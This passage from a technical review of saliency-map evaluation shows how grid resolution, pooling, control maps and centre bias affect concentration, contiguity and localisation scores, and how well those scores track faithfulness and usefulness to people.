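Many papers reduce the curve to one number, but that number depends on the range of fractions it covers. A leads B by 0.88 to 0.80 when averaged over top-k fractions from 0 to 10%, but B leads by 0.80 to 0.68 when the range extends to 20%. The average precision that Choe and colleagues use for segmentation masks covers every level of recall, and would give 0.80 for B and 0.47 for A. None of these numbers shows that the curves cross.

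Aksoy's summary is the area under the IoU curve for thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. It depends on how a method spreads its values, although the paper calls it threshold-free. Squaring every value in a map changes neither the order of the cells nor any curve over k, but a cell with a value of 0.5 drops to 0.25 and passes only 5 of the 19 thresholds instead of 10. The summary therefore tends to be higher for maps with many high values, such as LIME's. The highest possible score is 0.9 instead of 1, because the range of thresholds is 0.9 wide and Aksoy doesn't divide by it. This explains the entire 10% gap that the paper reports between LIME's summary and its score at any single threshold.

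Some methods don't produce a curve. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divide an image into regions and search directly for the set of k regions that best supports the model's answer. They point out that the best set may not be the first k regions in a step-by-step ranking, because some evidence is useful only in combination. The best pair, for example, may not include the best single region. The fairest comparison for the resulting mask is at the k used in the search, because extending it to larger k would only add ties.

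Averaging over images can obscure as much as averaging over k. In Aksoy's experiment, Blur IG, a variant of Integrated Gradients that uses blurred versions of the image, ranked fifth of seven methods overall. It ranked second on the smallest third of lesions, with 0.096 against XRAI's 0.106, and sixth on the largest third. Its score was the same for both groups, while the other six methods' scores nearly doubled or more than doubled from the smallest lesions to the largest.

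## How grid resolution changes the scores

A top-k fraction selects a fixed share of a map, so the number of cells selected depends on the map's native grid. For one photograph, the top 5% could be two cells of a Grad-CAM map or about 2,500 cells of a gradient map. Resizing every map to the same size doesn't solve the problem, because resizing also changes the scores.

### Typical native grids

The table is for a 224×224 image. A vision transformer splits the image into square patches, here 16×16 pixels, and many attribution methods for it give each patch one score.

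| Saliency map | Native grid | Pixels per cell | Cells in the top 5% | Smallest step in overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on a ResNet | 7×7 | 1,024 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Patch scores of a vision transformer | 14×14 | 256 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Gradients | 224×224 | 1 | 2,509 | 0.0004 |

Not every transformer has the middle grid. *Does Explainability Transfer?* includes three (Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S) that shrink the image as they process it and end on a 7×7 grid. Their Grad-CAM maps show visible blocks, which the paper attributes to the grid rather than to the object or the Grad-CAM variant.

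A map with one score per pixel can also show traces of a coarser grid. Pixel-level maps of vision transformers often show the patch pattern, which *Playing the network backward* suppresses by averaging the maps of several transformed copies of the image.

### Enlarging and pooling

There are two common ways to enlarge a map. Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies each cell's value to every pixel the cell covers. Bilinear enlargement places each cell's value at its centre and gives each pixel a weighted average of the values at the four nearest centres, with closer centres counting more.

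Pooling lowers a grid's resolution by dividing it into blocks and replacing each block with a single cell. Mean pooling gives that cell the average of the block's values, and max pooling gives it the highest value.

Bilinear maps look smoother, but the smoothing moves importance across cell borders. Suppose one cell in the interior of a 7×7 map holds all the importance, and the bounding box covers exactly that cell. These are the scores at 224×224, with k equal to the area of the box:

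| Score | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Top-k overlap | 1 | 0.88 |
| Energy share | 1 | 0.56 |

Bilinear enlargement turns the flat square into a peak that reaches halfway into the neighbouring cells, so almost half of the importance ends up outside the box. Pooling the enlarged map back to 7×7 doesn't undo the spread, and gives a Gini coefficient of 0.92, compared with 0.98 for the original. A researcher who needs a coarse map should therefore start from the native one rather than an enlarged copy.

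### The Gini coefficient

Nearest-neighbour enlargement leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged, because it only clones cells. Mean pooling of absolute values can lower the coefficient or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. The argument has two steps:

1. Replace every cell with the average of its block, while keeping the fine grid. This is the same as moving importance from higher cells to lower ones within each block until they are equal. Each such transfer lowers the coefficient.
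2. Merge the equal cells of each block into one. This reverses cloning, so the coefficient doesn't change.

The coefficient therefore stays the same only if every block was uniform before pooling. The argument also requires blocks of equal size. If one block is a single cell with value 1 and the other is three cells with value 3 each, pooling raises the coefficient from 0.15 to 0.25, because the two blocks now count equally despite their different sizes.

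How much the Gini coefficient falls depends on where the high-valued cells lie relative to the boundaries of the pooling blocks. The table shows the 8×8 example, which has four cells of value 10 and sixty of value 1, pooled to a 4×4 grid.

| Where the four high cells lie | Before pooling | Mean pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2×2 block in one corner of the grid | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
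| A 2×2 block at the centre of the grid | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| The four corners of the grid | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

The block in the corner fits exactly into one pooled cell, which keeps the value 10. The central block crosses the pooling boundaries in both directions, so each of its four cells is averaged with three ones in a different pooled cell. This gives four pooled cells with a value of 3.25 and twelve with a value of 1. Placing the four 10s in the corners of the grid gives the same values. Shifting a block by one cell can therefore lower its pooled Gini coefficient as much as scattering it.

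Max pooling can raise the Gini coefficient, which mean pooling never does. When the tens are separated, max pooling gives each one its own pooled cell with a value of 10. The tens then fill four cells out of 16 instead of four out of 64, and the coefficient rises.

Mean pooling affects noise much more strongly. Pooling the absolute values of Gaussian noise from 224×224 to 14×14 averages 256 values per cell. This makes the cells nearly equal, so the Gini coefficient falls from about 0.41 to about 0.03. The coefficient roughly halves each time the grid's side halves, to 0.21 at 112×112, 0.11 at 56×56 and 0.05 at 28×28.

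The same Gaussian noise on the same 14×14 grid has a Gini coefficient of 0.03 if a program takes absolute values before pooling, but about 0.41 if it takes them afterwards. When the program averages the signed values first, positive and negative values partly cancel, which leaves Gaussian noise with a smaller spread. The Gini coefficient ignores scale, so the absolute values of these averages still score about 0.41, as they would without pooling.

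Cancellation between positive and negative values can even raise the Gini coefficient. Suppose a map has two blocks, one with the values 5 and −5 and the other with 5 and 5. The absolute values are all equal, so the coefficient is 0. Averaging the signed values within each block gives 0 and 5, which have a coefficient of 0.5. Signed pooling might still suit a researcher who wants each region's net evidence for the class, but a region where strong evidence for and against the class cancels out looks the same as an empty one.

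### Top-k overlap

When the top 5% of a 7×7 grid is rounded to two cells, the overlap on one image can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, unless cells can be counted as partly inside the bounding box. An average over a thousand images can still be precise, but a comparison on a single image means little. A smaller problem is that no whole number of cells makes up exactly 5% of the grid, since two cells are 4.1% and three are 6.1%.

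The edges of a bounding box rarely follow the edges of coarse cells, so a program also needs a rule for the cells that the box covers in part. Suppose a 60×60 box lies at the centre of a 224×224 image. On the 7×7 grid, it covers all of the central cell, 44% of each of the four cells beside it and 19% of each of the four diagonal ones. If the map's two highest cells are the central one and the one to its right, the overlap depends on the rule:

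| When a cell counts as inside | Cells that count | Overlap by chance | Overlap of this map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its centre is in the box | 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Any part of it is in the box | 9 | 0.18 | 1 |
| In proportion to the area inside | 3.5 in total | 0.07 | 0.72 |

No map could score higher than this one under any of the three rules, so the choice of rule changes the chance level and the ceiling as well as the score. Counting in proportion to area is the most natural choice, because its chance level equals the box's share of the image, 7%. It also gives the same result as copying whole cells to pixels and counting the pixels.

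Copying and then selecting the top 5% of pixels isn't quite the same, because 2,509 pixels are two full cells plus 461 pixels of a third. All 1,024 pixels of the third cell have the same value, so which 461 are included depends on how the program breaks ties. Bilinear enlargement removes most of these ties, but it does so by adding differences within the cell that the attribution method didn't measure.

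Coarse cells can also make localisation look more precise than it is. *Does Explainability Transfer?* warns that the strong pointing-game scores of Grad-CAM on its 7×7 networks show only that the peak of a coarse blob fell somewhere on a large central object, not that the map follows the object's outline.

### Contiguity

The neighbour share is useless if a program enlarges the map before scoring it. As with superpixels, a selection of whole cells copied to pixels has a contiguity of 1, even if no two of the cells touch. If the selection includes only part of one cell, as with the 2,509 pixels above, the score stays close to 1. Even if the program chose the 461 pixels from that cell at random, only about 40 of them would be isolated, and the contiguity would be 0.98.

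Trędowicz and colleagues avoid this by scoring the patches themselves. Across their three video datasets, Integrated Gradients scored 0.45 to 0.51, their own method 0.86 to 0.90, and the random control 0.21. If they had copied the selected patches to pixels, all of these scores would have been 1, the same as for the control that always favours the centre.

On very coarse grids, contiguity can depend on only one or two selected cells. With one cell, contiguity is always 0. With two, it is either 0 or 1, and two cells chosen at random on a 7×7 grid touch only 7% of the time. The aligned block in the 8×8 example has a contiguity of 1 with k = 4, but after pooling to 4×4, the same top-k fraction gives k = 1 and a contiguity of 0.

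Copying each cell of a map into a block of pixels doesn't change the number of connected components or the largest component's share, because it neither joins nor splits groups of cells. But it does increase the summed differences between neighbouring cells. Copying a 7×7 map to 224×224 multiplies the sum by 32, since each border between two cells becomes 32 pixels long.

The native grid can also affect how smooth a map looks even when the attribution method stays the same. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) computes gradient maps at successive layers of a network and enlarges them all to the size of the image. The maps from deeper layers highlight the same object but look smoother, which the paper attributes to their smaller native grids. The increase in smoothness does not show that deeper layers use more connected evidence.

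### Effects of the model and of the grid

When the same map is scored on two grids, any difference in the scores comes from the grid or the resizing. A difference between two models' scores reflects the models if the attribution method, grid and processing are the same, but published comparisons often change the grid along with the model.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) acknowledges that Grad-CAM's smooth regions may score better than pixel-level gradients when the target is large, because smoothing removes noise. But it argues that resolution doesn't fully explain its results. Feature Permutation is also coarse, since it assigns one value to each 16×16-pixel patch, but its results hardly depended on whether the model was pretrained, while Grad-CAM's varied considerably.

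This is good evidence that coarseness alone doesn't determine the results, but we can't tell from it how much of the gap between Grad-CAM and gradients comes from the grid. The paper's comparisons between models are safer than its comparisons between methods, as long as the models have the same final grid.

#### Standard and adversarially robust CLIP

Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, kept the attribution method fixed and changed the model. CLIP is a network trained to match images with text. The researchers trained decoders to predict CLIP's internal representation of a photograph from brain scans of a person viewing it. They then replaced the original CLIP with versions adversarially trained with one of two procedures, TeCoA or FARE, at two strengths each.

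The saliency maps were made by occlusion, which meant covering squares 3 to 65 pixels wide and recording how far the match between the scan and the image fell. To save computation, only every third pixel in each direction was tested. The table gives the lowest and highest of four people's average Gini coefficients, each based on the same test images.

| Model | Average Gini coefficient at full resolution |
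|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 0.232–0.235 |
| TeCoA, weaker | 0.232–0.241 |
| TeCoA, stronger | 0.242–0.255 |
| FARE, weaker | 0.246–0.262 |
| FARE, stronger | 0.259–0.277 |

The robust versions of CLIP have higher Gini coefficients than standard CLIP in nearly every case, but the largest gap is about 0.04. The coefficient varies far more between images, from 0.06 to 0.46 for standard CLIP and from 0.03 to 0.69 for the robust versions.

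Bok and colleagues then pooled the maps to increasingly coarse grids and measured their entropy, which is lower for more concentrated maps. The entropy of standard CLIP's maps stayed fairly stable, while the entropy of the robust versions' maps fell. They report a similar contrast for the Gini coefficient, but they plot the values without listing them.

The max pooling used in this analysis can make maps look more concentrated at coarse scales. In the 8×8 example, it raised the Gini coefficient from 0.34 to 0.52. Because max pooling might bias the result, the researchers repeated the entropy analysis with mean pooling and found the same contrast between the models.

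The other is their normalisation, which divides entropy by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of cells. Normalised entropy changes under cloning. Suppose a 224×224 map is made of uniform 16×16 blocks and has a normalised entropy of 0.989, a typical value in the study. Pooling it to 14×14 merges only identical cells, so its Gini coefficient stays the same, but its normalised entropy falls to 0.977. Part of the fall for the robust versions could therefore come from the normalisation.

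Neither effect easily explains the whole contrast, because all the models went through the same processing. Plausibly, standard CLIP's maps have more of their variation in details smaller than the pooled cells, so pooling averages it away. The robust versions would then have more of their variation in larger regions.

In the same study, the top 1% of pixels for standard CLIP and for a robust version had an average IoU of 0.03 to 0.09, where chance would give 0.005. On a 224×224 map, the top 1% is about 500 pixels, enough to fill a square 22 pixels wide. Two such squares side by side on the same face would have an IoU of 0. A low IoU at pixel level is therefore weaker evidence that two models use different features than an equally low IoU on a coarse grid.

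#### Input resolution in reinforcement learning

Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, trained agents by trial and error on 16 simple video games, using input images at resolutions between 48×48 and 112×112 pixels. The larger images showed the same scene in more detail.

The networks Impala and Impoola differ in how they use their last feature grid. Impala passes on every position separately, so its next layer grows with the image. Impoola averages each channel over all positions, so its next layer stays the same size. Impoola's game scores improved consistently as resolution increased, while Impala's improved little and then fell in the main experiment.

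The researchers computed gradient maps for Starpilot, a game with small, fast projectiles, to see whether Impoola had become more focused. They capped the highest 1% of absolute gradients, scaled the values to between 0 and 1, and measured the share of pixels below 0.1. Like the Gini coefficient, this "mask sparsity" rises as a map concentrates on fewer pixels.

Mask sparsity for Impoola's choice of action rose from about 0.72 at 64×64 to 0.82 at 112×112. It stayed largely constant for Impala on levels the agent hadn't trained on. Trumpp and colleagues conclude that higher resolution lets a suitable network focus more tightly on the agent, enemies and projectiles.

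The number of pixels above the threshold rose from about 1,150 to about 2,260, but their share fell from 28% to 18% because the total number of pixels roughly tripled. Whether the lower share reflects a sharper focus depends on whether these pixels fill objects or trace their outlines. If they fill the same objects at both resolutions, their share should stay the same. If they trace outlines of a fixed width in pixels, their number grows in proportion to the side of the image rather than its area, so their share would fall from 28% to 16%, for a sparsity of 0.84, even if the same objects mattered to the network.

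Impala's maps showed no clear rise in sparsity, which is evidence against this explanation because both networks received the same images on the same grids. Impoola's gradients for the value of a situation, as opposed to the choice of action, also showed no clear rise. But Impala's maps and the value maps were diffuse, and thinner outlines would affect diffuse maps less. Impoola's better play at high resolution makes a real change in focus plausible, but the rise from 0.72 to 0.82 can't show how large that change was, especially with saliency results from only one game.

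A direct test would be to mean-pool both maps to 16×16 cells, using blocks of 4×4 pixels for the smaller map and 7×7 pixels for the larger one. If Impoola's sparsity still rose on this common grid, thinner outlines would be a much less likely explanation.

### The case for a common coarse grid

The same approach works for comparing attribution methods. Because detail missing from a coarse map cannot be recovered, every finer map is averaged down to the coarsest native grid in the comparison. All methods then have the same number of selected cells, the same steps, the same chance levels and the same treatment of the bounding box.

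Pooling also helps separate pixel noise from larger structure. If a gradient map's Gini coefficient falls from 0.5 to near 0.03 at 14×14, nearly all of its concentration was at the scale of single pixels. If it falls only to 0.3, the map gives some regions more importance than others.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) uses common regions in this way. It enlarges Grad-CAM maps to image size and divides them into blocks of 8×8 or 16×16. It also tries superpixels and, for brain scans, a standard atlas with 95 anatomical regions. Atlas regions are meaningful to a doctor, but they differ in size, so the averaging argument for the Gini coefficient holds only if each region is weighted by its size. Small blocks don't add detail, because several can lie inside one Grad-CAM cell.

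The effect of lower resolution can be hard to predict. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) compares attribution methods on very large images and computes some deletion scores from maps stored at only 256 to 330 pixels a side. Deletion scores measure how the class score falls as the most important pixels are removed. For RISE, storing the maps this way changed the deletion score by at most 0.018 on two sets of images but by 0.16 on a third, and the paper leaves out the affected results for that third set. Deletion is a different measure from the three discussed here, but the example shows why a check on one dataset may not be enough.

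The main drawback of a coarse grid is that it loses fine detail. In the 8×8 example, the 2×2 block at the centre of the box has a contiguity of 1, and the four cells at the box's corners have a contiguity of 0. Pooling to 4×4 turns both into the same map, so they get the same score on every measure.

A coarse grid weakens the saliency of thin objects most. Suppose a cable two pixels wide crosses a 32×32-pixel cell, with a value of 10 against a background of 1. The cell's average is 1.56, so a contrast of ten to one becomes less than two to one, and another cell with weak, uniform saliency could easily rank higher. A coarse grid also lowers overlap scores for small objects. If a 20×20 box lies inside one such cell, it covers 39% of the cell, so even a map that selects only that cell scores 0.39 under the area rule. For cables, blood vessels or distant traffic signs, comparing methods on a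 7×7 grid would treat them equally mainly by removing the detail that makes the finer methods useful.

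## Whether high scores mean faithful or useful maps

Researchers who rank attribution methods by these scores usually assume that a sparse, contiguous map that overlaps the object is also a good explanation. Comparisons of the scores with separate tests of faithfulness and usefulness only partly support this assumption.

### READ and two maps that ignore the video

Trędowicz and colleagues made the most complete comparison when they introduced READ, measuring concentration, contiguity, localisation and faithfulness for the same maps. READ explains VideoMamba, a video classifier that processes the patches of a clip in sequence, updating a running summary, and bases its decision on the summary at one position. READ splits that summary into contributions from individual patches and estimates how much each contribution changed the class score.

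The researchers compared READ with Integrated Gradients, Layer-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't average its gradients over all positions) and MambaLRP (relevance propagation adapted to this type of network). They also scored two control maps, a fixed blob at the centre of every frame and random noise. The clips came from Something-Something v2 (people handling objects), Kinetics-400 (human actions) and COIN (instructional videos).

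Their faithfulness score combines two tests. The insertion test starts with a blank clip, restores patches starting with the most important, and records the class probability. The deletion test removes patches from the full clip in the same order. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so it is high when the top patches are enough to restore the prediction and removing them makes the probability fall sharply.

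The table shows the results on Something-Something v2. The localisation and faithfulness figures are for the small version of VideoMamba, and the boxes surround hands and objects in 300 clips.

| Map | Cells holding half the importance | Contiguity | Pointing game | IoU with boxes | Energy share | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre control | 36% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.32 | not measured | 0.10 |
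| Random control | 29% | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| Layer-CAM | 18% | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11% | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| MambaLRP | 7% | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| READ | 2% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.39 |

The centre control uses neither the clip nor the model, yet it has perfect contiguity. It beats Layer-CAM in the pointing game, ties with Integrated Gradients, and comes within 0.01 of READ on IoU. Its faithfulness is about a fifth of MambaLRP's. Trędowicz and colleagues cite its contiguity as a reason not to treat their concentration and contiguity scores as evidence of faithfulness.

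Random noise looks more concentrated than the blob. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the top fraction f of cells holds f × (2 − f) of the total, which reaches one half at f = 0.293, exactly the random control's figure. The blob fades gradually from the centre, so it needs more cells to reach half.

READ is more concentrated and more contiguous than MambaLRP on all three datasets, but MambaLRP is more faithful on all three (0.474 to 0.390 on Something-Something v2, 0.547 to 0.452 on Kinetics-400 and 0.610 to 0.547 on COIN). MambaLRP is also more faithful for every size of VideoMamba. The researchers developed READ, so they had no reason to favour MambaLRP. READ does better when the test ranks whole frames instead of patches. For the small model, it leads on COIN (0.298 to 0.253) and Kinetics-400 (0.144 to 0.139), while MambaLRP leads on Something-Something v2.

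The two methods with the tidiest maps were also the two most faithful. Of the other two, Integrated Gradients produced more concentrated but less contiguous maps than Layer-CAM on every dataset, and its maps were more faithful only on COIN. Four methods are too few to establish whether tidier maps are generally more or less faithful.

One step in READ gives a cleaner comparison, because it changes how concentrated the map is while the method and model stay the same. At the same patch, some parts of the network can provide evidence for the class while others provide evidence against it. READ measures their agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplies the patch's score by the square of that number, so a patch with an agreement of 0.5 keeps a quarter of its score. This helps make the maps sparse.

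Multiplying by the agreement itself is a gentler correction. In that experiment, it made the maps more faithful on both datasets when the test replaced patches with an average colour. When the test dropped the patches from the sequence instead, the correction still improved the ranking of frames, but it made the ranking of patches less faithful on Kinetics-400 and hardly changed it on Something-Something v2. Whether the sparser map was more faithful therefore depended on how the test removed patches.

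### Control maps and centre bias

The centre control benefits because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle of the frame, but other maps that ignore the model can also score well. Kuturin and colleagues used three controls when they explained their detector of AI-generated photographs: random noise, a centred blob and a map of the edges in the image. They tested these controls on 200 photographs in which an AI tool had edited one region. Each photograph had a mask marking the region the tool was meant to change.

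The table shows the controls and three of the fifteen methods. Average precision measures how well a map ranks pixels inside the mask above the others. The deletion advantage is the average extra drop in the detector's score from blurring a map's top regions rather than a random map's. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Map | Pointing game | Average precision | Deletion advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
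| Random control | 0.075 | 0.170 | 0 by definition |
| Centre control | 0.560 | 0.462 | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) |
| Edge control | 0.650 | 0.380 | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) |
| Occlusion | 0.605 | 0.256 | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) |
| Region ensemble | 0.440 | 0.466 | 0.155 (0.124 to 0.193) |
| Pool decomposition | 0.240 | 0.138 | 0.045 (0.019 to 0.073) |

In the pointing game, the edge control beat every method that produced usable maps for all 200 photographs, but neither it nor the blob clearly beat noise in the deletion test. Pool decomposition, which scores patches by their contribution to a late stage of the network, passed the deletion test but had lower average precision than noise.

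The blob's performance also depends on the size of the target. On the 58 photographs with small edits, the region ensemble had a higher average precision than the blob, 0.336 to 0.290. On the eight with the largest edits, the blob scored higher, 0.925 to 0.743, because an edited region that fills most of the picture nearly always includes the centre.

Kuturin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness followed none of the localisation rankings, which seems slightly too strong. In their published figures for the fourteen methods with usable maps on nearly all the photographs, deletion advantage has a rank correlation of about 0.65 with average precision and about 0.73 with the pointing game. So among real attribution methods, the better-placed maps did tend to be more faithful. These photographs are a favourable case, because a good detector should find its evidence in the edited region. On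 60 fully generated photographs, where the evidence can be anywhere, deleting the centre of the image lowered the detector's score less than deleting random regions.

Centre bias can affect faithfulness tests too. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* reports insertion scores on ImageNet photographs, where restoring the middle usually restores the subject. For a ResNet-50, a centred blob scored 0.576, compared with 0.352 for noise, and beat two of the thirteen attribution methods. On the deletion test, where lower is better, the blob scored 0.194, worse than noise at 0.152. Faithfulness tests therefore need control maps as much as localisation tests do.

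In video, a map can also favour a frame because of its position in time. VideoMamba processes the first frame just before the point where it reads out its decision, which gives that frame an advantage unrelated to its content. For the small model, Layer-CAM ranked the first frame as most important in 72% of COIN clips, compared with 3% by chance. COIN marks when each step of a procedure happens, and Layer-CAM's top frame fell within the marked step in 18% of clips, compared with 44% for random scores. A map that concentrates on one frame for this reason has a high Gini coefficient, but it mainly reflects the order in which the model processes the frames.

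A simple way to detect maps that ignore the model, such as the control maps, is to replace the model's weights with random ones and compute the map again. For the small model on Something-Something v2, the new maps from all four methods in the READ comparison had an absolute correlation of at most 0.06 with the originals. The centre control's correlation was 1.00 because its map hadn't changed. Passing this check is only weak evidence that a map is a faithful explanation.

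### When the object is not the evidence

A control map can score well even though it is unfaithful to the model. A faithful map can also score badly. For the classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow, a faithful map highlights the snow, which lies mostly outside the animal's bounding box. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) points out that bounding-box scores assume the model uses only what is inside the box.

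Suppose a classifier takes 60% of its evidence for "boat" from the boat and 40% from the water around it. These are the energy shares of three maps:

| Map | Energy share |
|---|---|
| A faithful map | 0.60 |
| A map that exaggerates the role of the boat | 0.85 |
| An outline of the boat, made without the classifier | 1 |

Here the ranking by energy share is the exact reverse of the ranking by faithfulness. A higher score is an improvement only up to 0.60, the share of evidence that the classifier takes from the box. Above that, a higher score means a larger error. Since nobody knows the true share in advance, the score alone can't show whether an increase is an improvement.

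When a saliency map highlights the background, an intervention can help show whether the map is wrong or the model uses the background. If blurring the water makes the model's score for "boat" drop sharply, a map that highlights the water is probably right.

The problem is most serious for people who want to find faults in a model. If they choose an attribution method by its overlap on a benchmark, they will tend to choose one that favours objects, which may miss the reliance on backgrounds that they hoped to find. Overlap is safer for comparing two models with the same method. Lower overlap for one model may mean that it relies more on context, though the method could also be less faithful to one model than to the other.

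### Images with a partly known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building images in which they know where the evidence should be. In the grid pointing game, they arrange photographs of four different classes in a 2×2 grid and compute the saliency map for one class. The score is the share of the map's energy that falls in that class's quarter. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the classifier had recognised with at least 99% confidence, so that each quarter should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

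This arrangement removes centre bias. A centred blob covers all four quarters equally, so it scores 0.25, the same as a uniform map. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, both the blob and random noise scored 0.250, while the thirteen attribution methods ranged from 0.280 to 0.905.

The grid test can still rank methods differently from other tests. RISE had the lowest grid score of the thirteen methods but the best insertion score on the ResNet-50. h-Shap, which repeatedly divides the image into quadrants and scores the relevant ones, had a high grid score of 0.797, but its insertion score of 0.513 was below that of the centred blob.

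The main weakness of the grid is that the classifier processes all four photographs at once. If two quarters contain different breeds of dog, the fur or ears of one dog can raise the score for the other breed. A map that highlights both dogs gets a lower score, even though it may be faithful.

Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version called DiFull. The network processes the photograph in each quarter separately and gives it its own classification output. Nothing outside a quarter can influence that quarter's output, so any importance the output's map places elsewhere must be wrong. They also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class, whether or not the output depends on it.

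Grad-CAM failed this part of the test. It averages its gradients over all positions, so it highlighted both corners when only one could affect the output. Integrated Gradients was almost perfect, partly because the gradient of an output with respect to a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. On ordinary grids, however, its pixel-level maps were almost as likely to place importance outside the correct quarter as inside it. An intermediate version of the test, which keeps some of the connections between quarters, gave much the same results as DiFull.

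A map can get a perfect score on these tests whether it highlights a dog or the grass behind it, as long as it stays in the right quarter of the grid. The ordinary grid is unlike the photographs most classifiers train on, and DiFull tests the attribution method on a modified network. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they can identify impossible attributions but can't check whether those within the quarter are correct.

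Rao and colleagues also found that part of Grad-CAM's usual advantage comes from where researchers apply it. Grad-CAM normally explains only the last stage of a network, while Integrated Gradients explains the whole network, from the pixels up, which is harder. When the team applied Integrated Gradients to the last layer as well, it localised about as well as Grad-CAM on the grids.

### Focused attention and correct answers

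People may also take a focused map as a sign that the model answered correctly. Mann and colleagues tested a version of this belief on three vision-language models that answer questions about images: LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. They compared how tidy each attention map was with whether the answer was correct.

Over 3,090 questions, correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of separate attended regions (95% interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 with the entropy of the attention map (95% interval −0.047 to 0.024). Both intervals include only very weak linear relationships.

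More elaborate analyses of attention did somewhat better. A classifier given eleven attention features predicted correctness with 52% to 55% accuracy, close to chance. A larger one that used all 32 layers of a model reached an AUROC of 0.725, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used the model's internal state at a single layer reached 0.956. Attention therefore carries some information about correctness, but it isn't visible in how tidy the map looks.

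Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention still lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points for PaliGemma. Masking a random 30% might also lower accuracy, so that comparison is needed to tell how much of the drop is specific to the most-attended patches.

This study is only indirect evidence about saliency maps, because attention is an intermediate step in the computation and an attention map doesn't directly measure each patch's influence on the output. Correctness is also different from faithfulness. If a model mistakes a cat for a dog, a faithful map should highlight the cat, and that map can be as tidy as the map for a correct answer.

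The mix of questions might also hide a relationship. The total of 3,090 matches the combined size of three of their test sets, which include 1,000 counting questions. A model may need to attend to five separate regions to count five apples, but one region could be enough to confirm that an apple is present. Calculating the correlation separately for each type of question would be more informative.

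### Better-placed maps and people's decisions

Usefulness requires a test with people. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 non-experts to judge whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence. Most groups also received one visual aid:

- a Grad-CAM map;
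- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small region that best preserves the prediction;
- a map from a program that finds the most prominent object and has no access to the classifier;
- three similar photographs from the training data.

The table shows the average accuracy of the participants' judgements. The photographs included some that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier.

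| Visual aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of map were not statistically significant, so people did about as well with a map made without the classifier as with one that explained it. On the dog breeds, people using Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than people without a visual aid.

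The maps did help on unaltered ImageNet photographs, where people who saw any of the three kinds beat the classifier's own accept-or-reject rule by 6 to 8 percentage points, compared with 4 points for people who saw only the classifier's confidence. But the map made without using the classifier helped about as much, so this gain isn't evidence that the participants learned anything about how the classifier worked.

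Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether people were more accurate when they saw maps with higher localisation scores. They correlated each map's scores with the accuracy of the people who saw it, using 150 correctly classified photographs from each dataset. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for a hit-or-miss version of IoU. For Grad-CAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

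There are two reasons to be cautious about these low correlations. As few as two people may have seen some combinations of photograph and map, so the accuracy for a single photograph is noisy, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. The researchers also calculated the correlations only for photographs with correct labels, where accuracy is the share of people who accepted the label. A well-placed map might increase that share by making the label more convincing, in which case it could also make people accept wrong labels.

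The study also compared only fairly readable maps. Nguyen and colleagues dropped plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot because those maps were too noisy to help people. This is informal evidence that a map must be reasonably tidy to be useful. Among maps that were tidy enough, better placement seems to have made little difference to people's decisions.

The more recent ratings that Bhusal and colleagues collected from students in 2026 measure satisfaction with a map instead of the quality of a decision. Kuturin and colleagues hoped to help moderators who handle refund claims, but did not test whether their maps did so.

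### Raising a score without a better explanation

Researchers can train a model to produce high-scoring maps. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, used the Gini coefficient in this way. Ordinary training minimises the model's error. They instead minimised

error − 2λG,

where G is the Gini coefficient of the inputs' average absolute attributions across the dataset, and λ sets how much concentration counts relative to accuracy. They used this to predict patient deaths from health data, where it can be sensible to rely on only a few measurements. They report a sparser model that also performed better when training data were limited.

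For images, Erion and colleagues penalised the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels' scores. Saifullah and colleagues use the same sum, rescaled, to measure smoothness. The resulting maps from Erion and colleagues' model looked smoother, and the model was more accurate on noisy images, with more than twice the ordinary model's accuracy at high noise levels. But accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.93 to 0.85.

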